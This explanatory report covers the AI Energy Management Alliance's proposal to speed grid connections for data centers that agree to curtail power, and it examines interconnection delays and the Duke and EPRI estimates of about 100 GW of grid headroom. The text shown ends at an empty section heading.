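# The AI Energy Management Alliance's Proposal to Connect Flexible Data Centers to the Grid Sooner

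## Why new data centers wait years for a grid connection

The AI Energy Management Alliance is a group of AI and energy companies that wants American utilities and regulators to connect data centers sooner if those data centers agree to draw less power when electricity is scarce. Developers now plan single sites that need as much electricity as roughly 700,000 homes. Such a site takes two to three years to build, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer because of how utilities plan for their busiest hours.

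### Peak and average demand

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity. Utilities measure it in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is the total drawn over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws 100 MW for 24 hours uses 2,400 MWh. Apart from what batteries and reservoirs can hold, power plants have to produce electricity at the moment people use it. The grid therefore needs enough plants and thick enough wires to meet the peak, which is the highest power that customers draw together, even if it lasts only a few hours a year.

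Average demand is much lower than peak demand. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts US generation of 4,539 billion kilowatt-hours this year, an average of about 518 GW. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on large-load connections, assumes a load factor (the ratio of average to peak demand) of 0.6 for a typical power system, which would put the national peak near 860 GW. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) puts average use of the grid at 50%. Sivaram founded Emerald AI, one of the companies behind the alliance. The two figures are compatible if his compares average demand with total installed capacity, since utilities keep a reserve above the expected peak. The alliance's claim that the existing grid has 100 GW of room for flexible data centers depends on the capacity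 that is unused when demand is below its peak.

### From request to energization

A small business that wants electricity calls the local utility and gets a meter, but a large load, meaning a single customer of perhaps 50 or 100 MW or more, goes through a process called interconnection. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report from the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power engineers, divides this process into seven steps. Thomas and Matevosyan caution that only a minority of US utilities and regions have all seven, and that many still improvise.

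The developer first talks informally with the utility about sites and dates. The developer then files an application with the project's size, technical design and growth schedule, and pays a deposit. The utility screens the request for obvious obstacles and decides at what voltage to connect the data center. According to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, loads above 20 MW typically connect to the high-voltage transmission network because the local distribution system would struggle to carry them.

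Engineers then conduct a system impact study, in which they add the new customer to a computer model of the grid and check for problems. The basic test is a power-flow study under contingencies. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, transformer or power plant, and the grid must be able to withstand it without overloading the remaining equipment. Suppose that two lines, each able to carry 300 MW, feed an area whose demand peaks at 250 MW, and a data center asks for 100 MW more. With both lines working, the area has 600 MW of capacity for a peak demand of 350 MW. But if one line fails at the peak, the other has to carry 350 MW, which is 50 MW over its limit, so the request fails the test. The utility will want a stronger line before it agrees to serve the whole request.

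Engineers also simulate the seconds after a disturbance, and data centers have made this harder. In July 2024, a routine fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, and the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of demand. Older load studies could not predict this because they focused on steady conditions.

A facilities study turns the findings into engineering designs for the substation and other equipment. The customer and the utility then sign an interconnection agreement that fixes costs, schedule and operating duties. Construction of the upgrades normally begins only after they sign, followed by testing and energization, when power begins to flow. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), a guide from the Texas grid operator, warns applicants that they may be unable to energize their full load on the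 date they requested.

### Where the years go

Construction is often the slowest step. Kahrl and Frick cite the 2025 guide of American Transmission Company, a transmission utility in the upper Midwest, which allows 6 to 18 months for planning and studies and another 18 to 60 months for any work that extends a line. A project that needs a line extension would therefore wait two to six and a half years.

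Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has similar waits. Its main utility, Dominion Energy, used to connect large customers in three to four years. In 2024 it added one to three years, Axios (2024) reported, for a total of up to seven. The longer wait applied only to data centers above 100 MW that Dominion had not yet evaluated, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia* (2024). Seven years has since become the standard figure for the regions with the longest waits. *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, still uses it after the federal orders of June 2026.

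Sivaram writes of waits of "a decade or more", longer than either utility quotes. Thomas and Matevosyan say a major new transmission line takes about ten years, with seven for planning and permitting and three for construction, so Sivaram's figure may hold for a customer whose connection depends on such a line. Nobody can say with confidence how common that is, because most utilities do not publish their queues or their customers' actual waits.

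Applicants cause some of the delay. Developers who cannot tell how long a utility will take, or what it will charge, sometimes file several applications for one facility and keep whichever comes through first. The utility's engineers have to study them all. Developers also send technical data late or change their plans, so the engineers must redo finished studies.

### Two different shortages

A request can run into two separate obstacles, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

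A transmission shortage is local, so another site fifty miles away might have spare capacity. The lines and transformers that serve the site cannot carry the extra power in every condition the planners must consider, as in the example of the two lines. The region may have plenty of power plants, but their output cannot reach this customer safely until the utility builds or upgrades equipment.

A capacity shortage is regional. Capacity means generation, or an equivalent reduction in demand, that someone has committed to have available when demand peaks. If a region's commitments fall short of its expected peak plus a reserve, a new data center widens the gap wherever in the region it connects. A new power line to the site helps only if it brings in power from a region with a surplus. Closing the gap takes more power plants or less demand at the peak. Power plants have their own interconnection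 queue, which stood at 2,130 GW at the end of 2025, according to FERC's *2025 State of the Markets Report* (2026). Solar and storage made up about three quarters of it, while proposed gas plants had grown by 87% in a year to 255 GW. Kahrl and Frick point out that where new plants take several years to get through the queue, that wait may be the main thing delaying data centers too.

The shortage of capacity varies across the country. The head of operations at PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, said before the summer of 2026 that data center growth was "outpacing the addition of new generation", as quoted by WDAD Radio. But California's grid operator told federal regulators that it faces no systemic shortfall, and New England's said it was confident that its markets would cope, according to a summary of their filings by the law blog Climate Solutions Law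 (2026).

Capacity and transmission shortages occur in different hours, which matters for any data center that offers to cut its draw. A region usually runs short of capacity in extreme heat or cold, when demand is high everywhere. Dominion's record demand, for example, came during a cold spell in January 2025. A cut by almost any large customer in the region then helps, provided the lines can carry the power it frees. A transmission shortage occurs when particular lines are heavily loaded or out of service, and only customers who draw power through those lines can relieve it. A data center that promises to power down on the ten hottest afternoons of the year may help the region greatly but do nothing for its own substation on a mild October day when one of the two lines is out for repair. A developer who faces both shortages needs an arrangement that covers both sets of hours.

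### Firm service, and who decides

Large customers almost always receive firm service, which means the utility plans to supply them in every hour, including the peak. According to Kahrl and Frick, the utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution the customer needs at all hours, builds whatever is missing, and recovers the cost from that customer or from all customers. Operators can still cut off firm customers in an emergency, but planners cannot count on doing so.

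Federal rules have long let the owner of a new power plant accept "as available" use of the transmission network in return for a cheaper and possibly quicker connection. Electricity customers have had no such standard option, so a data center developer who could do without the last 50 MW for a few hours a year has had to wait in the same line, for the same upgrades, as a developer who always needs full power.

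Four kinds of organization share the decisions about connecting a data center. The utility receives the application, studies the local effects, builds the connection and, in most cases, sells the customer its electricity. In many states it must also find the generation to supply that customer. In regions with a grid operator, the operator runs the transmission network and the wholesale market, plans regional lines and checks whether there will be enough capacity. Grid operators traditionally left new customers to the utilities, and by early 2026 only those in Texas, New York and the central plains had interconnection processes for large loads. The state commission regulates the utility's retail rates and terms. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets across most of the country, but its authority over transmission does not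 extend to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

A big data center usually buys its power at retail, which states regulate, but it connects to the transmission network, which the federal government largely regulates. FERC has standardized the interconnection of power plants since 2003 but, when Kahrl and Frick wrote, had declined to do the same for customers. Its inquiry into whether it should do so drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On June 18, 2026, the commission ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads, but the orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes.

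### Why planners assume constant demand

When studying connection requests, utilities have generally assumed that a data center would draw its full requested power in every hour. Firm service requires a utility to supply the customer even when demand on the grid peaks, so the utility has to assume the data center will be running then, unless the utility has a dependable way to ensure otherwise.

The assumption also has some support in how data centers use power. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a presentation by the head of Dominion's data center practice, puts the industry's load factor at about 90%, far above the figure of about 60% for a whole power system. The federal government's long-term model treats server demand as essentially flat through the day (EIA, *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock*, 2026).

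But a load factor compares a customer's average draw with its own peak, so it can show that demand is steady but not whether demand ever reaches the figure on the application. Demand may often stay below that figure. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines the requested grid connection as the facility's total power needs "plus design margins", so the request includes some slack. Data centers can also take years to fill with equipment.

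Planners still have reason to be cautious. Kahrl and Frick describe a 300 MW data center with 250 MW of on-site generators. When the generators are running, it needs only 50 MW from the grid. If they fail and the computers keep running, the grid must immediately supply the other 250 MW, and the utility's other customers bear the risk. Studying the site at 300 MW avoids this problem but requires upgrades that may sit idle most of the time. Planners can safely use a lower figure only if the customer is bound to it and the equipment enforces the limit.

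### How much demand there is, and how much is only on paper

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. (A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.) They expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 depending mostly on how many AI chips operators install and how hard they run them. The 2024 figure averages out to about 22 GW. FERC staff counted more than 50 GW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The gap between these two figures only loosely indicates how far actual use falls below nominal size, because they come from different methods and are a year apart in a fast-growing industry.

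Requests for grid connections far exceed current demand. In June, ERCOT (2026) was tracking requests from large loads totaling about 474 GW, up from just over 410 GW in March. Data centers made up about 90% of the June total, which is close to the average output of all US power plants combined. In Virginia, Dominion has told state regulators of 70 GW of data center demand, compared with an all-time peak of about 24.7 GW for all its customers (JoJack, 2026). Blackwell (2026) told PJM that the data centers Dominion already serves reached a combined peak of 4 GW in 2025.

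Much of what is in these queues will never be built. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that companies have only had to fill out an information form to join the Texas queue. ERCOT is now sorting the projects that have land and financing from the rest. Developers also propose the same project to several utilities, so one data center can appear in several queues, and utilities often have trouble spotting the duplicates.

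Official forecasters therefore count only part of the requested demand. For its 2025 forecast, the California Energy Commission proposed a middle case that counts 70% of the demand from data centers with a signed service agreement, 33% from those with an active application, and nothing from inquiries. Even after such adjustments, the totals may be too high. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), a consultancy's compilation of forecasts, shows that US utilities and planners expected the national summer peak to grow by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, with data centers responsible for about 55% of the growth. The report criticizes the forecasts for neglecting how many projects will be finished. In the short run, slow connections have held demand down. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reports that several grid operators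 cut their summer 2026 forecasts because data centers were coming online later than planned, although national demand was still on course to rise by 11 GW in a year.

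## Who formed the alliance and what it asked for

Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA announced the AI Energy Management Alliance on September 16, 2026. Emerald AI is a startup in Washington, D.C., whose software adjusts how much electricity a data center uses. NVIDIA's launch statement, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), describes the group as a coalition for data centers that manage their electricity use in response to grid conditions. Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026) calls it a trade group. Frank Lacey, an energy industry executive, is the alliance's executive director.

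### The members

Eighteen launch partners joined the three founders. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists them all, drawing on the launch announcement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only AI developer on the list besides Google. The electricity companies are the utility National Grid and the power producers AES, Constellation, NRG and RWE, though AES also owns utilities in Indiana and Ohio. Fluence makes large batteries, Analog Devices makes chips for sensing and power control, and Voltus signs up businesses to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Camus, Encoord, GridUnity and Splight sell software for planning or running the grid. Verrus develops data centers, Calibrant Energy installs on-site power systems, and Generate Capital finances infrastructure. The other two are ClearPath, a conservative clean-energy policy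 organization, and PassKey.

The 18 launch partners and the founders make 21 members, but published counts vary. Sivaram gives 18 member companies, which matches the launch partners alone. In *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, Harder (2026) counts 20 companies and organizations, one fewer than the full list, and the reason is unclear. Lilly (2026) mentions "over a dozen launch partners" in *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back*.

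### An older association with the same initials

The alliance is the successor to the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, which EnerNOC, Comverge and Johnson Controls set up in 2014 to promote demand response, meaning paid or contracted reductions in electricity use by customers who are already connected. Wood, in *Wellinghoff to Advise New Demand Response Trade Association*, reports that Jon Wellinghoff, a former chairman of FERC, became the earlier group's strategic counsel. Walmart joined to represent the customer side, according to Greentech Media's *Jon Wellinghoff Joins Forces With Demand Response Heavyweights for New Advocacy Group*. Lacey, who now runs the successor, helped to start the earlier group and was its vice chairman while he worked for Comverge.

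The original association told Utility Dive that it would work on education and advocacy before FERC, grid operators and the states, but would not lobby. The Advanced Energy Management Alliance's *AEMA Comments on 2015 Draft IEPR* (2015), filed with the California Energy Commission, describes the group as a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, the category for business leagues. According to Harder, Sivaram told reporters before the relaunch that the association had become largely inactive by 2026.

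The goals and membership have changed since 2014. The old association wanted market rules that paid customers for using less power, while the new one mainly wants customers still waiting for a grid connection to get a larger one sooner. Four power producers and a utility now belong to the alliance. When the old association began, its founders were already fighting utilities and power producers before Pennsylvania's utility commission over the cost of demand-response programs. Wellinghoff expected more such resistance from traditional suppliers, telling Utility Dive that demand response "will cut into their profits".

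### What each side would give

Sivaram addresses the alliance's request to governors, regulators and federal policymakers. The founders' statements, taken together, would have data centers commit to:

- drawing less power from the grid when it is under strain, by slowing, pausing or moving computing work, discharging batteries, or running generators on site;
- accepting defined duties before they connect, including ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance;
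- meeting common technical requirements and sharing operating data;
- making their reductions verifiable and enforceable.

In return they would receive:

- a faster route to a grid connection;
- a larger connection than they could otherwise get;
- interconnection charges that take account of the upgrades they help to avoid and of other benefits to the grid.

In the earlier example of the two lines, the utility can promise a new data center only 50 MW of firm service, because one line may fail at the peak. If the data center can be relied on to shed 50 MW immediately when a line fails at the peak, the utility could let it draw 100 MW the rest of the time without building anything.

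The alliance wants others to write these rules, and publishing them does not commit its members to curtail any electricity use. Google has agreed with utilities that about 1 GW of its demand can be reduced, but it made those agreements outside the alliance.

The alliance describes its approach as technology-neutral, meaning that a data center may reduce its draw by any method, and performance-based, meaning that regulators would judge the data center by the service it delivers. Parker breaks that service down into response speed, duration, predictability and behavior during an emergency. For example, a data center that has to reduce its draw from 100 MW to 70 MW could pause the training of a model, discharge batteries or start gas turbines, and each method would count as performing equally well if the grid meter read 70 MW.

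A 30 MW battery that stores 120 MWh runs out after four hours at full power, which may be enough for a summer evening but not for a three-day cold spell. A rule based on performance therefore has to set a minimum duration, or the cheapest equipment will qualify even if it can't last through a shortage. The alliance's published principles also set no emissions condition, so a gas turbine would earn the same credit as a paused computing job, provided the site had the air permits it needed.

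### The four principles

NVIDIA's statement lists four principles, each about a sentence long. Regulators, grid operators and utilities would have to supply most of the detail.

The alliance wants a data center's duties on ride-through, curtailment and contingencies settled before it connects. Developers would then know what they were designing and financing, and grid engineers would know how the site should behave in a disturbance. The sudden loss of 1,500 MW of data center load in northern Virginia in 2024 shows why engineers need to know this.

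The utility would write these duties into the interconnection agreement, usually under terms that the state commission oversees. Where a grid operator runs the transmission network, it might need to change its tariff, and FERC would have to approve the change. Texas could act without FERC's approval.

The alliance has not proposed a maximum number of curtailment hours, the share of demand a data center must be able to shed, how much notice it should get, or a penalty for failing to curtail. It also does not say whether these duties would end once the utility finishes its upgrades. These terms determine whether a developer can accept curtailment in exchange for an earlier connection. A lender can estimate the cost of up to 50 hours of curtailment a year, but an open-ended duty is much harder to price. The hours also have to match the kind of shortage, local or regional, that is delaying the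 connection.

The alliance wants standard technical requirements, performance metrics and sharing of operating data. A company that builds in ten states may have to negotiate flexibility separately with ten utilities. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found in June that data center companies and utilities were both still looking for common operating guidelines.

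Some of this work is under way elsewhere. EPRI, the power industry's main research institute, is working with its members on a framework called Flex MOSAIC, described in its *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*. The framework is meant to give utilities, grid operators, regulators and developers a shared way to describe and evaluate a large load's flexibility, whatever technology provides it. Utilities could adopt such a framework voluntarily, or a grid operator could require it across a region. FERC could also write a national standard for connections to the transmission network, as it did for power plants in 2003, although the states' authority over retail service would limit the standard's reach.

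The alliance has not said which standard it favors, who would maintain it, how often a data center would have to report, or who could see the data. Access could be contentious, because a detailed record of a site's power use could show competitors how heavily a company is using its chips.

The alliance's central request is for faster, "risk-adjusted" pathways for customers whose commitments are credible and verifiable. It does not define "risk-adjusted", but the term probably means that a utility would require less of a customer, or move sooner, when it had good reason to trust the promised reduction in power use or when a failure would do little harm.

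Utilities conduct most of the studies and build the connections, so they and the few grid operators with their own process for large loads would have to create these pathways. State commissions would have to approve any new class of retail service. FERC can press the grid operators it regulates, and it began to do so in its June orders.

The alliance does not say how much sooner a flexible data center would connect. The answer depends on which step the utility shortens. On American Transmission Company's timetable, faster studies alone could save at most a year and a half, while permission to start drawing power before the line work is finished could save up to five years. The alliance also does not say whether a flexible applicant could move ahead of an earlier applicant seeking firm service. This will matter a great deal to the earlier applicant where a substation has room for only one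 of them.

Sivaram has set a stricter condition than NVIDIA's statement does. Harder reports that he thinks a site should earn a faster or larger connection only when its promised reductions are "verifiable and enforceable". NVIDIA's list of principles does not include the word "enforceable". Verification shows whether a data center reduced its draw. If it did not, enforcement means that the owner pays a penalty, loses part of its connection, or has its power cut by the utility. Planners who leave a line unbuilt because of a promised reduction need this kind of assurance, because a meter reading taken after an overload comes too late to prevent it.

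The alliance wants interconnection costs to reflect a data center's actual effects on the grid. Parker says these should include benefits such as avoided upgrades and improved ramping capability. Ramping capability is how quickly power plants can change their output or customers can change their demand, which the grid needs when, for instance, solar generation falls at sunset.

FERC would decide how transmission owners recover costs under the rates it regulates. State commissions would decide how to divide the costs that reach retail bills among customers, and utilities or grid operators would do the underlying calculations. Those calculations are hard because, to value an avoided upgrade, engineers have to estimate what the utility would have built, and when, if the data center had taken firm service.

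NVIDIA also says in its statement that flexibility could "avoid or defer" upgrades. Nobody has to pay for a new line that a utility never needs, but someone has to pay if the utility builds it six years later, and the alliance has not said whether that would be the data center that arrived first, the next large customer, or everyone. It also has not said whether a developer would keep its discount after failing to curtail.

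The alliance would most naturally fill these gaps in proposals to regulators. It says it will develop technical and operational approaches, work with utilities on interconnection and advocate for policy. But by early December, the press had reported no new members and no filings by the relaunched group with FERC or a state commission. Routine filings often go unreported, so the alliance may have been more active than reported.

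### What the members stand to gain

Emerald AI has the most direct interest. It markets its software as a way to ease grid strain, shorten waits for a connection and avoid high peak prices, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported in February that investors valued the company at roughly $250 million. Blum (2026), in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*, likens the product to a fast pass for grid connections. That benefit is worth little unless utilities agree to connect the software's users sooner, so the company's prospects depend heavily on the rules the alliance wants.

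The three founders also have financial ties, so their agreement about flexible data centers doesn't come from unconnected companies. Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* (2025) reported that NVIDIA took part in Emerald AI's $24.5 million first funding round and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, invested as an individual.

NVIDIA's larger reason for wanting faster connections is that its customers cannot run its chips without power. Google and Anthropic need computing capacity for their models. Lilly adds that flexible sites fit Google's aim of running on carbon-free energy around the clock and could help its new data centers clear regulatory hurdles.

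AI developers would also bear much of the burden, since chips that slow down during a shortage do less work. The loss could be small compared with the benefit of opening a year or two early. A data center that gave up half its computing for 50 hours a year would lose about 0.3% of its annual output. But developers do not yet know how many hours a year they would have to cut back, and batteries or generators that keep the chips at full speed cost money too. Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance*, doubts that developers will invest in flexibility if the savings are smaller than expected, particularly if an ordinary connection is quicker.

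Battery makers such as Fluence gain from technology-neutral rules because batteries let a data center draw less power from the grid while its computers keep running. Voltus, which sells demand response services, could gain a new class of very large customers. Voltus and Emerald AI also belong to the Data Centre Power Coalition, which promotes on-site power and faster interconnection as well as flexibility, according to DataCenterNews. Sivaram told Heatmap News that his alliance is the only trade association focused purely on flexible AI data centers, which is consistent with the coalition's broader focus.

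The power producers' interest is more mixed. Flexible customers buy less at the peak, when electricity is most expensive, which caused the old dispute over demand response. But a data center that runs almost constantly buys far more electricity over a year than it cuts in a few dozen hours, so companies that own power plants gain if it connects sooner. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on data centers that connect faster and support the grid. Of those six companies, only AES and Constellation are launch partners of the alliance.

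National Grid, which had already worked with Emerald AI on a trial described by NVIDIA, would gain large customers and their revenue sooner. But utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they lose a chance to invest when flexibility makes an upgrade unnecessary. How strongly a utility supports the proposal may depend on whether it expects to run short of customers or construction projects first.

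Several of the largest data center companies are not on the launch list, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. Equinix and Digital Realty, which lease data center space to others, are also absent. A company's absence does not prove that it opposes the idea, since Digital Realty is working with NVIDIA and Emerald AI on a flexible site in Virginia, but the alliance cannot speak for the whole industry. Parker says the alliance brings together organizations that include regional grid operators, but none of the 21 members is an American regional grid operator. No ratepayer advocate is a member either.

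### Public opinion at the launch

On the day of the launch, the AP-NORC polling center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute released a poll in which 84% of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. Harder reports that more than half were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact. In the previous year's survey, 41% were that concerned and another 30% were somewhat concerned (AP-NORC, 2025).

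Seventy-nine percent of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported making developers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The alliance's principle on costs fits that view if flexibility removes the need for an upgrade. It is harder to defend if the utility builds the upgrade later and charges other customers.

The alliance responds to public worry by arguing that flexible data centers would hold bills down. Abraham Silverman, a Johns Hopkins scholar who is not involved with the group, told Heatmap News that effective flexibility could save consumers an enormous amount, because the hottest and coldest days create the need for extra transmission lines. Greenbaum warns that easier connections could instead attract so many new data centers that their combined demand cancels the relief. Sivaram himself called flexible data centers "a wonky topic", and Harder expects communities to be difficult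 to convince.

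## How much capacity flexibility could release

At the alliance's launch, Sivaram wrote that America could "unlock 100GW on our existing grid" if AI data centers were moderately flexible during the worst hours of the year. That is more than four times the average draw of US data centers in 2024, which was about 22 GW. He gave no source, but in a presentation three months earlier, in June 2026, his company Emerald AI had attributed "roughly 100 GW" to *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute.

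Tyler Norris, the lead author, was a doctoral student when the study came out in February 2025. He has since taken an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, and he spoke in favor of the alliance's approach when it launched. The study uses public data and a simple formula, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

### The Duke calculation

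Norris and colleagues studied 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand matched within an area. Together these authorities serve about 95% of the country's summer peak. Using each area's hourly demand from 2016 through 2024, the researchers found that average demand was typically 53% of the peak.

The researchers treated an area's highest recorded demand as the most its power plants can supply. They then added a hypothetical customer that draws the same power every hour, and calculated how much of that power it would have to give up to keep total demand from setting a new record.

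Let L(t) be existing demand in hour t, P the existing peak and N the new load. In each hour the new load has to cut

max(0, L(t) + N − P)

which is zero whenever the old and new demand together fit under the peak. Adding up these cuts over the year gives the curtailed energy. Dividing that by the most energy the new load could use in a year gives the curtailment rate:

curtailment rate = Σ max(0, L(t) + N − P) ÷ (N × 8,760)

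The researchers chose a limit for this rate, such as 0.5%, and calculated the value of N at which the rate reaches that limit. That value is the area's headroom, and the national figure is the sum of the headroom in all 22 areas.

Suppose an area has a peak of 100 GW and a developer wants to add 5 GW. To keep total demand within 100 GW, the new load must cut back whenever existing demand exceeds 95 GW. If that happens in 60 hours of the year, and existing demand averages 97 GW in those hours, the new load must cut an average of 2 GW, or 120 GWh in total. That is about 0.27% of the 43,800 GWh it could have used over the year (5 GW × 8,760 hours). Under a curtailment limit of 0.25%, the area has room for slightly less than 5 GW.

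If the new load doubles to 10 GW, it must cut back whenever existing demand exceeds 90 GW. It must cut 5 GW more in each of the original 60 hours, and it must also cut back in additional hours. If there are 240 of these, with existing demand averaging 92 GW, total curtailment is 900 GWh, or about 1% of the new load's possible use. That is nearly four times the rate for 5 GW. The first few gigawatts therefore need very little curtailment, and each additional gigawatt needs more than the one before.

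Norris and colleagues used separate peaks for summer and winter because regions plan differently for the two seasons. They also averaged the curtailment rate over nine years, so under a 0.5% limit, curtailment can exceed 0.5% in a year of extreme weather.

### What the study found

The researchers picked most of their limits from the range that existing programs use. One program in California, for example, lets utilities interrupt customers for up to 180 hours a year, or about 2% of the time. The table gives the national headroom at each limit, with the average hours and durations across the 22 areas.

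| Curtailment limit | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The alliance's 100 GW figure is the 98 GW result, rounded up. More than half of it lies in five areas: 18 GW in PJM, 15 GW in MISO (which runs the grid from the upper Midwest to Louisiana), 10 GW each in Texas and the central plains, and 8 GW in the territory of Southern Company (a utility in the Southeast). Areas with a few sharp peaks can add more load for their size than areas where demand stays high all season, because the new load coincides with high demand less often.

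Norris told Latitude Media, for *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, that a curtailment limit of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down for 90% of one day a year, and a limit of 1% to shutting down for 3.6 days. These equivalents show how little energy a data center would give up, but in practice it would have to cut its use by different amounts in dozens or hundreds of separate hours.

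### Average cuts and deep cuts

NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes the Duke result as 100 GW of room for data centers that can cut their power use by 25% for two hours at a time, for a total of fewer than 200 hours a year. These numbers all have a basis in the study, but the 25% is an average. At the 0.5% limit, a data center gives up the equivalent of 44 hours at full power, spread over 177 hours, for an average cut of a quarter of its load.

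A data center that could never cut its load by more than a quarter would fall short when the grid needed it most. Based on the figures that Norris and colleagues report, about 71 of the 177 hours require a deeper cut than that, and 22 require more than half. In the worst hour, existing demand equals the peak, so L(t) = P and the formula gives a required cut of N, the whole new load. If 100 GW of data centers cut only 25% in that hour, the other 75 GW would add to the peak, and utilities would need power plants to serve it.

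Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested the alliance's number in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. Johnson and Blanford work at EPRI, which runs its own program to develop flexible data centers and so has no obvious reason to play the idea down. Their model divides the country into 16 regions and finds the cheapest way to run power plants, batteries and the lines between regions in every hour. The researchers kept the supply of plants and batteries at 2024 levels and added between 10 and 150 GW of constant new load. They priced curtailment at $100,000 per MWh so that the model would use it only when nothing else could balance the grid.

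This much more detailed method gave almost the same energy estimates as the Duke study. Adding 100 GW required the new loads to give up 0.5% of their annual use, the same share Duke found. Adding 125 GW required 0.9%, slightly less than Duke's 1% for 126 GW. The number of hours with deep cuts was also similar. At 100 GW, Johnson and colleagues found 66 hours a year with a cut of more than a quarter and 26 with a cut of more than half.

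They drew a much less encouraging conclusion because they also looked at the deepest cut and the longest event. With 100 GW of new load, 15 of the 16 regions needed a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour. The longest event lasted 13 hours on average and 43 hours in the worst region. A site facing such an event has to shut down or supply nearly all its own power. If it builds generators or batteries for this purpose, flexibility may only move the new capacity to the customer's side of the meter rather than avoid its cost.

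At 50 GW the curtailment events were much shorter, and none lasted longer than eight hours. No region needed curtailment in more than 20 hours a year. But 14 of the 16 regions still needed a cut of more than 90% at least once, and seven regions needed one that deep even at 25 GW. Without any curtailment, the existing system had room for about 10 GW.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that, with practical limits on curtailment, their idealized cases support only about half of the 100 GW figure. The two studies therefore differ mainly on how much interruption a data center can accept, and very little on the grid itself. A developer with full backup power might accept 146 hours of curtailment a year, the average at 100 GW, so the higher figure could be realistic for that developer. A developer who can only slow down some of the computing can't use most of this headroom, no matter how few hours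 of curtailment are involved.

### More output from the same power plants

The Duke method uses only demand data. It assumes that if an area once served 100 GW, it can do so again in any hour of the same season. A new load of 98 GW that ran all but 0.5% of the time would use about 854 terawatt-hours a year, or 19% of expected US generation in 2026. Existing plants would have to produce all of this additional energy in hours when they now run at part load or stand idle.

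Some of those plants may not be available in the mild months of spring and fall, when owners do maintenance. Norris and colleagues applied the summer peak to April, May, September and October, and the winter peak to March and November, but an area that can supply 100 GW in July may have much less in April.

Solar power causes a similar problem. Imagine an area with 85 GW of conventional plants and 20 GW of solar panels, where demand peaks at 100 GW on a summer afternoon. By nine in the evening, demand has dropped to 84 GW, but the panels produce nothing, so the area has 1 GW to spare. The Duke formula would let a new 5 GW load run at full power because the total of 89 GW is well under the afternoon peak, but the area would be 4 GW short. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that the riskiest hours are moving away from the peak in regions with a lot of renewable energy.

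They also give two reasons why their estimate could be too low. Utilities keep more capacity than they need for the highest expected peak, and the study counts none of this reserve as room for data centers. Real data centers don't draw constant power, so they would exceed the limit less often than the study's hypothetical customer. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the reserve exists to cover plant failures and unusual weather, and a grid operator that gave it to new customers would have less protection against both.

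Johnson and colleagues settle part of this dispute. Their model accounts for what each type of plant can produce hour by hour, and they still found enough energy for 100 GW. Most of the added power in the model came from existing coal and gas plants, and its carbon emissions per megawatt-hour were higher than the grid's current average. When the researchers allowed new plants in the model, emissions from the added supply fell by as much as 24%.

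Batteries add some room for new load that the Duke method cannot measure. In the EPRI model, 90% of the first 10 GW of new load went to California, Texas and the southern part of the Mountain West, where operators could shift the discharge of existing batteries into the hour when supply was tightest. This stops working as the new load grows, because a battery that has to cover more hours runs out of energy.

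### Headroom in the wrong places

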